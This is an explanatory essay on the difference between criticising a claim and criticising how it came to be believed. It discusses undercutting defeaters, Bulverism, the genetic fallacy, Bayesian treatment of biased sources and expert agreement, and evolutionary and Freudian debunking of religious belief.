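# Criticising a claim and criticising the reasoning behind it: when the second can stand in for the first

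## What separates criticism of a claim from criticism of the reasoning behind it?

People who disagree with a view can argue about the subject itself, with evidence that a drug does not work or that a bridge will not carry its load. They can also argue that money, fear, loyalty or careless thinking led others to hold the view. Logic textbooks have long listed remarks about the person among the fallacies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* defines, as a working definition, as arguments that seem better than they are. Some philosophers think it is too sweeping to treat all such remarks as fallacies. The origin of a belief may have little bearing on whether the belief is true and still matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to take it on trust.

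Suppose that a scientist at a cosmetics company says that the company's new skin cream is safe, and points to a study she ran. Four people answer her:

- The cream causes burns.
- The study had no control group.
- The company paid for the study.
- She cannot bear to have been wrong.

The remark about burns is a criticism of the claim. If it is correct, the cream is not safe, no matter who says it is. The remark about the control group is a criticism of her argument, because without a comparable group of people who did not use the cream, nobody can tell whether its users had more skin trouble than they would have had anyway. The payment is a fact about the source of the claim. The last reply is about her state of mind, which no one else can observe.

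Object-level criticism addresses whether a claim is true, using evidence or argument about its subject matter, while meta-level criticism addresses how people came to hold or defend the claim. LessWrong's *object level and meta level*, an entry on a web forum about reasoning, gives the greenhouse effect as an object-level reason to worry about climate change and the agreement of most scientists as a meta-level one. Meta-level considerations can therefore support a claim as well as count against it. The burns and the missing control group are both object-level matters here, since a reader can judge a study's design without knowing anything about the person who ran it. Usage varies, however. Aikin and Casey (2025), in *Meta-Arguments, Para-Arguments, and Intentionally Bad Arguments*, use "meta-argument" for any arguing about arguments, which would include the complaint about the control group.

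The generator of a belief is the process that produced it, such as observation, inference, self-interest, fear or group pressure. The payment and the psychology are both generators. Most beliefs have several generators. The scientist may think the cream is safe both because she looked at the test results and because her job depends on it, and a critic who points out her job has not discredited the results.

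### Rebutting and undercutting

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock describes two ways in which new information can defeat an argument that supports its conclusion without guaranteeing it. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, has good reason to think that all swans are white. If they then see a black swan in Australia, they must give up that conclusion, although their earlier observations are still correct.

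The black swan is a rebutting reason, one that supports the opposite of the conclusion. A rebutting reason need not be decisive. If Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, his word counts against the generalisation even though ornithologists are sometimes mistaken. Suppose Simon, whom the listener trusts, then says: "Don't believe Herbert. He is incompetent." Simon has given the listener a reason to stop treating Herbert's word as evidence. Pollock calls this an undercutting reason. It is not evidence about swans, and Herbert may still be right by accident.

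Of the four replies to the scientist, only the one about burns rebuts her claim. The other three at most undercut her reasoning. Rebutting versus undercutting is therefore a different distinction from object level versus meta level. Pointing out the missing control group is an object-level criticism, but it leaves open whether the cream is safe.

Criticism of the reasoning behind a claim leaves open whether the claim is true, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A customer might reason that a cream must be harmless because it comes in a white jar. That reasoning is worthless, but the cream may still be harmless. If a bad argument made its conclusion false, anyone could prove the cream safe or dangerous by arguing badly for the opposite.

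Undercutting can still indirectly change what a listener ought to believe about the subject. In Pollock's example, Herbert's report had defeated the belief that all swans are white. Once Simon discredits Herbert, the old observations justify that belief again. Likewise, if customers had complained of burns, and the company's study was the only ground for dismissing their complaints, then a fatal flaw in the study makes those complaints count as evidence again. They give the listener reason to think the cream harmful. Without them, the same flaw would leave the listener with no view on whether the cream is harmful.

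### Three things a critic may conclude

When a woman says a cream is safe, the reply "She only says that because they pay her" can mean that the cream is not safe, that she isn't justified in believing it is, or that listeners should not rely on her opinion. People who reply this way seldom specify which they mean, and the three conclusions need different support.

To conclude that the claim is false, a critic needs a reason against the claim itself, such as the burns. Bad reasoning behind the claim does not provide one, except in the unusual case where that kind of reasoning tends to produce false beliefs on the subject.

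A critic who wants to show that the scientist's belief is unjustified has to address all the evidence she has for it. On Pollock's account, a conclusion is justified as long as at least one argument for it remains undefeated. If she has also read three independent trials of the same ingredients, the funding of her own study is no reason to doubt those trials. In philosophy, a debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because of how it was formed, and much of the difficulty lies in showing that the person has no other good grounds for it. Even a successful debunking argument applies only to the person it describes, since a chemist at a rival firm might have excellent grounds for the same belief about the cream.

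A critic needs to know much less to conclude that listeners should give her word less weight. The critic need not know anything about this particular scientist if people in her position are, as a group, more likely to call a product safe whether or not it is. In medicine, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, drew on 75 papers comparing drug and device studies by who sponsored them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as the rest. If 60 in every 100 of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, about 80 in 100 of the sponsored ones would.

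That is a reason to discount sponsored research, but not nearly enough reason to ignore it. The usual checks on method did not account for the finding. The sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients to groups at random, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment), but their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. So a reader who checked only the design of a sponsored study might miss something that the sponsor's name would suggest. The reviewers rated the evidence on conclusions as low in quality and the evidence on results, where the ratio was 1.27, as moderate.

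Raw counts are harder to interpret. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding. The gap is consistent with bias, but companies have good reason to spend their trial budgets on products they already expect to work. Heavily cited trials are also not a representative sample of all trials.

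No comparable count supports the remark that the scientist cannot bear to have been wrong. The payment is on record, but a critic who wants listeners to discount her word because of her state of mind would have to show that she is in that state, and that people in it misreport the safety of skin creams.

How much a discount matters also depends on what she is asking her audience to do. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, a page from an online guide to fallacies, distinguishes testimony from argument. A known liar's testimony deserves little credit, but a liar can still make a valid argument, because validity doesn't depend on who makes it. A published study contains both testimony and argument. Readers have to trust that the measurements took place as described, but they can work out for themselves whether those measurements show the cream to be safe.

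### How readers respond

Psychologists have tested replies much like these four on ordinary readers. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 American college students, and then 199 adults from across the United States, a series of scientific claims, each attributed to a named researcher. In one, a Dr Martinez says that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Only some of the claims came with a criticism. Readers rated their attitude to the truth of each claim on a six-point scale, and the psychologists measured how far each criticism moved readers away from the claim, averaged over twelve topics.

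| Criticism, as worded for the foot powder | Shift, students | Shift, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| He fabricated data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| He fabricated data in an earlier paper | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| He is a paid consultant for the manufacturer | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| His degree is from a university with very low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Many in his field feel he is a sloppy researcher | −0.15 | −0.12 |

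The first four shifts did not differ reliably from one another, and the last two did not differ reliably from zero. A consultancy therefore lowered readers' support for the claim about as much as a missing control group did. Readers were not necessarily wrong to respond this way, because both facts undercut the evidence for the claim, and Barnes and colleagues had deliberately chosen unfamiliar or invented topics, which left readers with little else to go on. The response scale, which ran from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", also cannot distinguish readers who decided that the claim was false from those who merely stopped relying on it.

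Readers' indifference to incompetence is odder. Simon accuses Herbert of exactly that, and incompetence makes a person's word unreliable as surely as a bribe does. Perhaps readers took the line about sloppiness as gossip because it reported only what colleagues felt, whereas the consultancy was stated as fact.

### Bulverism, ad hominem and the genetic fallacy

C. S. Lewis, the British novelist and Christian writer, coined the name "Bulverism" for one abuse of criticising the reasoning behind a claim. In an essay of 1941, which he expanded under that title in 1944, he invented a thinker called Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy concludes that nobody needs to refute an opponent, because it is enough to assume that he is wrong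 and then explain how he came to be wrong.

Lewis had Freudians and Marxists in mind. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American free-market think tank, recounts his two examples in a commentary on the essay. The Freudian attributes admiration for Elizabeth I to a mother-complex, and the Marxist attributes belief in economic freedom to social class.

Lewis's rule was to show that people are wrong before explaining why they are wrong. In his example, a man does his accounts and believes that he has a large sum in the bank. Studying the man's wishes will not reveal whether he has the money, so someone has to check the figures. His psychology matters only if the arithmetic is wrong, in which case wishful thinking may explain the error.

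The rule seems right when the conclusion is that a claim is false. But Lewis chose examples that anybody can check, such as a column of figures or a triangle. A shopper cannot rerun the study of the skin cream. She has to decide how far to rely on it, and she may fairly count the company's money against it without first proving the scientist wrong. She would be making Bulver's mistake if she went on to say that the cream is dangerous and that the scientist denies it out of greed.

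Bulverism overlaps with the ad hominem argument, which uses something bad about a person or their situation against the view they put forward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three forms. In the abusive form, the objection is to a personal failing, as when someone rejects Thompson's plan for the wetlands because the police arrested her last year for hunting without a licence. In the circumstantial form, the objection is to an interest, as when people dismiss factory owners' studies of their own pollution as self-serving, although the studies may be sound. In the "you too" form, or *tu quoque*, the objection is to inconsistency, as when someone rejects a neighbour's advice to exercise regularly because the neighbour doesn't exercise.

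The genetic fallacy is broader, since the origin need not be a person's character or interests, and the mistake can favour a claim as well as count against it. The stock example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said he discovered the ring structure of benzene in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. As Fallacy Files points out, the dream is evidence neither for the ring nor against it. Chemists had to test the idea. Bulverism differs from both fallacies because a Bulverist assumes the view is false, without inferring this from the person or the origin, and then explains why someone holds it as if the argument were already over.

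Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, disputes that ad hominem arguments are fallacies. He notes that for centuries the phrase meant the respectable practice of arguing from premises one's opponent has already granted. Textbooks began using it for personal attacks only in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He also maintains that people who make such attacks in real life are hardly ever trying to prove a view false. They may be questioning a speaker's standing, asking a critic to explain an apparent inconsistency, or changing the subject. He says an allegation of bias legitimately puts an audience on its guard but does not prove a position wrong.

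One of Hitchcock's own cases makes this look a little generous. At a public talk in 2005, a Canadian climate scientist showed a slide stating that people with much to lose from a change of policy backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. When asked what the audience should conclude, the speaker answered that the critics "are not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth." A milder reading came only later, when Hitchcock suggested by email that the slide was a warning to examine the critics' arguments with care. The speaker replied that this was exactly the point.

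## Can the origin of a belief show that the belief is false?

The origin of a belief usually cannot show that the belief is false. Learning where a belief came from can cancel evidence for it but rarely provides evidence against it, because few ways of forming beliefs make people more likely to believe something when it is false than when it is true.

### Discovery and justification

Confusing a belief's origin with its merits is now called the genetic fallacy. In 1926 the American philosopher Mortimer Adler reviewed Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy* and complained of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation", by which he meant substituting psychology for logic. Philosophers usually trace the present term to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel's 1934 textbook, *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*. Klement writes in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) that the term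 first referred to a misuse of scientific method in which people confuse a theory's logical structure with the history of how scientists arrived at it.

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, made a similar contrast famous in 1938. As Ward explains in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (2010), how a physicist arrives at a theorem belongs to the "context of discovery", which psychologists and historians can study. How she later presents it to the public, explaining how the facts support it, belongs to the "context of justification". Ward reports a suggestion that the distinction had a political point for Reichenbach at the time. If nothing about the person who proposes a hypothesis bears on its scientific validity, nobody can dismiss a theory as "Jewish science".

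The two contexts can overlap. A clunking noise may cause a driver to believe that her car needs servicing, and the same noise is her evidence that it does. Textbooks disagree about what the fallacy covers. Some definitions cover only attempts to discredit a belief by its origin, and others also include attempts to support a belief by its origin. Klement found a textbook that gave the narrower definition but explained the mistake by saying that an idea's origin is irrelevant to its viability, which would rule out both kinds of attempt.

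### Klement's four schemes

The philosopher Klement asked which arguments from the origin of a belief work. His example is the belief that the cat is on the mat. Whether the belief is true depends only on where the cat is, but how someone came to hold it may depend on that too.

If the fact itself caused a belief, the belief must be true. For example, a woman may believe that the cat is on the mat partly because it is there and she saw it. Arguing from this origin to the truth of her belief is valid but not much use, since nobody could know that the cat's presence caused her belief without already knowing that the cat was there.

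The second scheme depends on a reliable process, one that produces true beliefs much more often than false ones. Klement's example is someone with 20/20 vision looking at a medium-sized object in daylight from three to ten feet away. A person in the next room who learns that the woman formed her belief this way has good reason to think it true, even without seeing the cat.

The origin of a belief can also show that the belief is false, if it was caused by a fact that contradicts it. Klement imagines a set of mirrors that makes a cat under the mat look as if it were on top. Anyone fooled by the mirrors believes that the cat is on the mat because it is actually under the mat.

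In the last scheme, the belief comes from an anti-reliable process, one that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Believing the opposite of whatever one's senses indicate would be such a process. Klement also suggests a teenager determined to disagree with his parents about everything, an example that assumes the parents are usually right.

Klement accepts all four forms of argument but thinks that people can very rarely use the last two plausibly. Most of the origins that critics complain about are merely unreliable. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives chance answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. Wishful thinking is also a poor guide, but what people hope for is sometimes true. Klement gives the political example of a candidate who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. Her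 motive gives voters no reason to think the position is wrong. If the position had cost her donations instead, voters might admire her courage, but her courage would not be a reason to think the position is right.

Anti-reliable processes are rare because being wrong consistently takes information. To get every question wrong on a true-or-false test, a student would need to know the answers. *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, a short entry on the LessWrong forum, says that faulty reasoning does not produce "antitrue" conclusions that a listener could simply negate. Reliable processes are more common. Eyesight, good thermometers and careful records generally match the facts, so a person defending a belief can often point to a reliable process behind it. A critic who wants to use the belief's origin to show that it is false has to show that the process behind it was anti-reliable.

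Klement mentions one small class of beliefs whose origins can show that they are false, which is beliefs that are about themselves. For example, the belief that all beliefs come from perception is false if it did not itself come from perception.

### What a believer's word is worth

Arithmetic can make the difference between unreliable and anti-reliable sources more exact. A shopper thinks there is a 20% chance that a cream fades scars, and the shop assistant tells her that it does. How much this should change her estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that he would say this if the cream works, divided by the probability that he would say it if the cream doesn't.

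Suppose he would recommend a cream that works with probability 0.9 and a useless one with probability 0.3. Out of 100 such creams, 20 work and he recommends 18 of them. The other 80 are useless and he recommends 24 of those. So 18 of the 42 creams he recommends work, and the shopper's estimate of the probability that the cream works should rise from 20% to about 43%. This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

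She then learns that he earns commission on every sale and would recommend any cream with probability 0.9. That means he recommends 18 of the 20 creams that work and 72 of the 80 useless ones. Only 18 of the 90 creams he recommends work, so her estimate returns to 20%, where it was before he recommended the cream. His recommendation would count against the cream only if he were more likely to recommend useless creams than good ones. That could happen if the shop paid him a bonus for clearing products that customers keep returning.

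| The assistant | Recommends it if it works | Recommends it if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows something about creams | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| Earns commission on every sale | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
| Earns a bonus for clearing returned stock | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 11% |

Klement's definition of an anti-reliable process needs care, because a source can be wrong most of the time and still be informative. For example, a tipster might pick the winner in three out of ten races, each with ten evenly matched horses. A horse he picks will probably lose, but his pick raises the probability that it will win from 10% to 30%. Klement also counts trust in an astrologer's very detailed predictions as anti-reliable. Such predictions nearly always fail because they are so detailed, and they would be just as improbable if no astrologer had made them.

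Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and AI, made the same argument about flying saucers in a passage that Econlib (2011) quoted. He wrote that the many embarrassing people who believe in them "cannot possibly be Bayesian evidence against the presence of aliens". These believers would be evidence against aliens only if aliens suppressed flying-saucer cults, because cults would then be less likely in a world with aliens than in one without.

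A forum post, *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, replies that this is too strong. Its example is a pair of Mormon archaeologists who publish on the same day. One claims to have evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian Aborigines. The claims sound about equally unlikely, but the post's writer would pay more attention to the second, since Mormons already have a religious reason to believe the first. If many Mormons turned out to find the Zulu claim in their scripture too, the writer would lose interest in that paper as well. The probability of the claim would then fall, but not below what it was before anyone published. Both writers are right about the shopper. Learning about the commission takes her from 43% down to 20%, but gives her no reason to go lower.

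A reader commenting on the post described a way to go lower. If many people badly want to find evidence for a claim and have found very little, the evidence probably does not exist. The failed search counts against the claim, and their motive matters because it suggests that they looked hard.

In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), the philosopher Maarten Boudry discusses a Ouija séance, where people rest their hands on a cup and it spells out words although nobody feels that they are steering it. Scientists explain this by tiny muscle movements that people make without noticing. Boudry asks whether anyone would really maintain that this explanation makes ghosts no less likely. It makes them less likely than an impressed participant thought a minute earlier, but no less likely than she thought before she sat down, and it is easy to lose track of that starting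 point. The explanation feels like a refutation because most people give ghosts a very low probability to begin with.

Real sources can come close to the assistant who recommends everything. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) cites a 1999 comparison of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with non-profit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that half of the drugs are good. Out of 100 company-sponsored reports, 95 avoid an unfavourable conclusion. Even if those 95 cover all 50 good drugs, a drug with such a report has only a 53% chance of being good. With non-profit sponsors, only 62 reports avoid an unfavourable conclusion, so the chance could be as high as 81%. Companies may choose better drugs to study, in which case the reader should start above half, but a result found in 95% of reports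 still can't raise her estimate much.

### Arguing from the fact that people believe something

The shopper knew how the assistant came to recommend the cream, but more often nobody knows how a belief arose, and people have to work out the most likely explanation. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning abduction. Klement uses the term "self-referential abduction" for an argument that something is true because the best explanation of why people believe it makes it true or probably true.

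Writing in 2002, Klement imagines being asked where the 2004 Summer Olympics will take place. He is sure it is Athens but cannot remember how he learned this. He knows he does not form such beliefs by guessing, so he probably read it somewhere reliable, and it is probably right. People use the same form of argument on larger questions. Some say physical objects must exist because nothing else explains so well why nearly everyone perceives the same ones. Others say the Gospels must describe a real life because that best explains why whole communities came to believe them. Klement endorses neither argument.

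Anyone who argues this way has made the origin of the belief a premise, so a critic may fairly propose a different origin. A critic of the argument about the Gospels might say that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the belief better. If someone cites their moral intuitions as evidence of moral truths, a critic might point to the culture that person grew up in. These replies don't commit the genetic fallacy, though they resemble it, because they challenge a premise that the other side chose to rely on. If they succeed, the argument fails, but the belief may still be true.

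Klement says that the critic's task here is easy because it only requires a reason to think that the proposed explanation is not the best one. But the critic has to do more than think of a rival explanation. Pressure to conform weakens the argument only to the extent that it would have led people to the belief even if the belief were false. If people would come to hold the belief with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, conformity partly explains why they hold it, but their holding it is still evidence that it is true.

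The same kind of reply can apply to a mathematician who has just finished a long proof of a surprising theorem. She may reassure herself that she is careful and seldom makes mistakes. A colleague can answer that she was short of time and under pressure to publish. That is a good reply to her reassurance but not to the proof, which the colleague can check for errors.

### "So many experts believe it"

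An appeal to the number of experts who hold a view is an argument of this kind. Anyone who makes it assumes that so many experts would be unlikely to agree if the view were false. A critic may reply that the experts are copying one another, and Goldman worked out when that reply succeeds.

Call the claim H, and suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe it. The likelihood ratio for the pair is the product of two fractions:

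- the probability that X believes H if H is true, divided by the probability that X believes H if H is false;
- the probability that Y agrees with X if H is true, divided by the probability that Y agrees with X if H is false.

The first fraction measures how much X's opinion alone supports H, and the second measures how much Y's agreement adds. If X is a guru and Y a blind follower, Y is certain to agree whether or not H is true, so the second fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80% of the time, whether or not X is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

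Suppose again that the claim starts with a 20% probability of being true, and that each expert would believe it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. One expert's belief raises the claim's probability to 43%. A second expert who independently reaches the same view raises it to 69%, and a third raises it to 87%. If a thousand people instead believe the claim only because the first expert does, the probability stays at 43%. If the second expert checks the first one's work a little, and would agree with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, their agreement raises the probability from 43% to about 53%.

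So a critic who blames the agreement on group pressure needs to know something about how the experts formed their opinions. Y's opinion adds weight if Y ran a separate experiment, or considered objections that X had overlooked and found answers to them. Y only needs to be partly independent of X. Goldman thinks laypeople may often presume some independence among scientists, who have reason to criticise one another, but he does not think they can simply follow the majority when experts are divided. He would not advise a layperson to side with creationists even if they came to outnumber evolutionary scientists.

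In *When experts disagree* (2006), Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. For example, if people choose whom to follow partly by who has been right before, a large following is some evidence that the leader is reliable. But a layperson who already knew the leader's record would learn nothing more from the size of the following.

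A correct charge of copying does not show that the experts are wrong. It means that their thousand opinions count as evidence only once. If that one opinion also turns out to be worthless, the probability of the claim goes back to 20%.

### When a discredited source should reopen a question

These calculations assume that a person can subtract a bad source and keep everything else. Yudkowsky, in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), doubts that people do this well. He agrees that the original cause of a belief is different from its present justification, which is the sum of all the support and opposition now known. But people change their minds less often than they think, and once they have an idea they tend to find support for it everywhere. They may later cite some of that support only because they already held the belief.

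He therefore advises people who discover that one of their fundamental sources is untrustworthy to doubt every idea that came from it and reconsider each as an open question, rather than adopt the opposite of what the source said. He also advises them to be suspicious if all of its ideas still seem right on reflection. His main example is people who no longer believe that God wrote the Bible but still think it full of indispensable ethical wisdom. The example is contentious, since such people may have good independent reasons for their ethical views. The suspicion is still sensible, because it would be surprising if an unreliable source were right about everything.

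In a more ordinary case, one reader of the essay learned that a close friend was a compulsive liar and stopped trusting what the friend said. But by then the reader remembered some of the friend's stories as facts and had forgotten who told them, which later caused some embarrassment.

Yudkowsky thinks that a belief's origin stops mattering once the evidence is clear-cut enough. Chemists have tested the ring structure of benzene so thoroughly that it no longer matters that Kekulé said the idea came to him in a dream, and it wouldn't matter if he had got it from a fraudulent medium. Yudkowsky considers it a fallacy to criticise a belief's origin as if that settled the issue when the belief has other justifications. Hal Finney, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, suggested the name "genetic heuristic" for the legitimate use of origins.

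Research on smoking, which Boudry describes, is a harder test than a dream. German scientists under the Nazis were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer. Hitler, who hated smoking, gave his own money to an institute that studied the dangers of tobacco. When Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry quickly pointed out this history.

By Yudkowsky's standard, someone who believed that smoking causes cancer only because of that institute's reports should have reopened the question on learning who had paid for them. They would then have needed evidence that did not depend on the institute. A textbook that repeated the German findings would not qualify, just as a follower who repeats a guru's claim adds no evidence for it. A new study would qualify if its results could have contradicted the claim. There is now overwhelming evidence of that kind, and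 as Boudry says, people would have found out that smoking is harmful even if the Nazi party had never existed.

The industry's argument would have been poor even without that evidence. A reader in 1945 who rejected every German study would have returned to the view of smoking she held before reading them, with no new reason to think smoking was safe.

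## When does learning where a belief came from remove the reason to hold it?

Learning where a belief came from removes the reason to hold it when the source has no connection to whether the belief is true and the believer has no independent grounds for it. A reader who stopped trusting the Nazi institute's reports on tobacco could look for other studies. Independent grounds for a religious or moral conviction are harder to find, because the feeling that it is right may come from the same source as the conviction.

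### Testing the premises of a debunking argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, set out the general form of these arguments:

- Causal premise: a certain process explains why someone holds a belief.
- Epistemic premise: that process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
- Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

An off-track process need not be random, as tossing a coin to decide what to believe is. Kahane describes a doting mother who thinks her son's behaviour is admirable and would think so whatever he did. Her opinion is perfectly predictable but carries no information about how he behaved. On some theories of justification, she could keep it as long as she does not know this about herself, but Kahane thinks that on no plausible theory could she keep it once she finds out. Her discovery is an undercutting reason in Pollock's sense, so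 it does not show that her son behaved badly.

Critics often give the causal premise too little attention. Kahane complains that writers in the humanities and social sciences make a surprising guess about what caused a view, treat the guess as established, and then treat the view as discredited. His example is the suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation, the estrangement of workers from their own labour, came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Marx may have had the disease, but a diagnosis would not establish that it produced his ideas.

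The critic does not have to prove every detail of the causal story. Kahane allows that it may be enough to make the story significantly more plausible than the alternative, that the belief came from a process that tracks the truth. But to show this, the critic has to present both explanations and compare them.

The off-track cause also has to explain enough of the belief. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. His modest musical talent therefore helps explain his belief, though it has nothing to do with whether the theory is true. This does not undermine the belief, because his reasons in physics also help explain it. Kahane requires the off-track process to leave no room for anything that tracks the truth. Marx's illness might only have drawn his attention to something he then found good reason to believe,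 in which case it would not meet this requirement.

When a bad influence explains part of a belief, the belief loses part of its support. Suppose that half the time the mother thinks well of her son's conduct out of love, whatever he did, and that the other half she judges it correctly nine times out of ten. She will then praise good conduct with probability 0.95 and bad conduct with probability 0.55. A neighbour who thought the son equally likely to have behaved well or badly should be about 63% confident that he behaved well after hearing her praise. Praise from an equally perceptive stranger would raise the neighbour's confidence to 90%.

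A person can later find good reasons for a belief that had a bad origin. Kahane separates this from rationalisation, in which the original motive also shapes the reasons the person finds. If Marx's self-loathing is why certain arguments looked strong to him, those arguments did not justify his belief, though Kahane accepts that they might still be good arguments by accident. He distinguishes whether someone's belief is justified from whether it could be, and debunking mainly bears on the first.

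Learning where a belief came from can remove the reason to hold it when the only reason was that the belief felt right. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone onto the track to stop it. The psychologist Joshua Greene has suggested that, because violence at close quarters is ancient, evolution gave people a strong aversion to it but not to killing at a distance with a switch. If someone's only ground for the distinction is that it feels right, and Greene has explained the feeling correctly, they have no ground left. They could appeal to a moral principle, but Kahane points out that this won't help if they adopted the principle because it fitted the feeling. He also thinks that evolutionary explanations of this kind are still far from detailed enough to establish the causal premise, which here is that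 the feeling evolved in this way.

"Off track" is also hard to define. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* (Egeland 2022) collects counterexamples to the usual definitions. The philosopher Richard Joyce holds that a belief loses its justification if a complete, well-supported explanation of it doesn't assume that it is true. But a commuter's plans can completely explain her belief that she will go to work at eight tomorrow without assuming that she will go, and the belief is reasonable even if a rail strike is going to stop her. The chemist Lavoisier believed the caloric theory of heat, which is false. No correct explanation of his belief could assume that the theory is true, but he may have had good evidence for it.

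Another definition counts a process as off track if the person would still have held the belief had it been false. Egeland answers with an example from the philosopher Roger White, in which jurors have fingerprints, eyewitnesses and DNA against a defendant. They reject an elaborate theory that someone planted all of it, and they are justified because such plots are rare, although they would have rejected the theory just as firmly if it had been true. Egeland concludes that no single test covers every successful debunking argument and that each argument depends on the details of its causal story. The likelihood ratio is still a useful guide to how much support a process adds to a belief, but the jurors' case shows that it does not measure the support the belief already had.

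### Freud on belief in God

In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), Sigmund Freud traced religious belief to a wish. A helpless child wants a father's protection, and an adult who faces illness and death wants it again. Freud called beliefs that arise from wishes "illusions", but he said that an illusion need not be false. His example was a girl who imagines that a prince will marry her, which has occasionally happened.

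Freud's other account is about guilt. As Boudry's essay for the Blog of the APA retells it, a "primal horde" of sons once killed their father, and their descendants inherited the repressed guilt. God is a projection of the dead father that somehow relieves it. Boudry separates the question of whether this story is true from the question of how much it would damage religious belief if it were. Repressed guilt over a prehistoric murder would plainly be an off-track source of beliefs about the universe, so the theory would be devastating if it were true. But few scientists now take the story seriously, and the theory fails at its causal premise, the claim that this guilt produced belief in God.

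The wish theory starts from the familiar fact that people find comfort in religion. It is harder to say whether this comfort explains their belief. Many believers also fear hell, and some would prefer a world in which nobody judged them. Freud's defenders would have to show that the wish produces belief even in these people, or restrict the theory to people whom belief consoles. They would also have to show how much of the belief the wish explains. A woman who turns to religion after a death in the family may go on to read its scriptures and weigh the arguments for God, and grief may explain only why she began reading. Unbelievers have wishes too, and as Kahane notes, both sides of a dispute can be open to debunking.

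The epistemic premise looks like the strong part of Freud's case. Frightened children would want a protector whether or not God exists, so a belief that came only from that want would be no evidence about God. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga attacked this premise.

### Plantinga's reply and the answers to it

In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), Plantinga distinguished the objection that religious belief is false from the objection that it is irrational or unjustified whether or not it is true. He took Freud's complaint to be of the second kind. Plantinga used "warrant" to mean whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. In his account, a belief has warrant if properly working mental faculties produce it in surroundings that suit them, and if the part of their design responsible for the belief successfully aims at truth. Freud's charge is then that the faculty behind religious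 belief aims at comfort rather than truth.

Plantinga answered that nobody can know this without first knowing whether God exists. If a loving God made human beings, he probably wanted them to know about him and gave them a faculty for doing so, which the theologian John Calvin called the *sensus divinitatis*, or sense of the divine. Belief that came from this faculty would probably have warrant. Even a wish for a heavenly father might be the means God chose. If there is no God, no such faculty exists and the belief probably lacks warrant. So a critic cannot stay neutral about whether God exists and maintain that belief in him lacks warrant.

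This is a good reply to anyone who uses the psychology to avoid the question of whether God exists. But it does not give the believer a reason to think her belief has warrant. She learns only that it probably has warrant if it is true, and she and the critic disagree about whether it is true. Warrant in Plantinga's sense can depend on facts that neither of them is in a position to know. The critic can instead ask what the believer ought to think, given everything she has learned about how people come to believe in God.

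Believers in ghosts can copy Plantinga's reasoning. If spirits wanted to communicate through a Ouija board, they might do it by causing the tiny muscle movements that scientists have found, and then trust in the messages would be well placed. A sceptic can accept this conditional and still not trust the board. She might also test the board by blindfolding the participants and turning it round without telling them. If the cup then heads for where the letters used to be, the participants were supplying the words. This test settles the dispute about the cause by gathering evidence about spirits and boards, the kind of enquiry Plantinga said the critic could not skip.

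Boudry, by contrast, thinks that religious belief lacks the conclusive independent evidence that would make its origin irrelevant. In his view, it rests mostly on spiritual experiences, the impression that nature shows design, and the fact that religion is found in every culture. Psychologists who study religion try to explain these same things. They think people evolved to notice other agents too readily, because missing an enemy was more dangerous than being startled by the wind in the leaves, and that the same tendency makes people sense invisible agents and see purpose in nature.

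This explanation has better empirical support than Freud's stories, and it applies to the believer's grounds as well as to her belief. If people would sense unseen agents just as often in a world without gods, their sensing them is no evidence of gods. Religion's presence in every culture would not be evidence either, for the same reason. Kahane reports that the philosopher Derek Parfit reasoned the same way about attitudes to pain. People would rather have had a great pain in the past than have a smaller one in the future. If evolution would have produced that preference whether or not it was justified, the fact that everyone has it does not help to justify it. Parfit added that this leaves open whether the preference is justified. Boudry goes further, writing that cognitive science explains why belief in God seems compelling "despite its falsity". The explanation does not show that the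 belief is false, as a reader objected in a comment under the essay.

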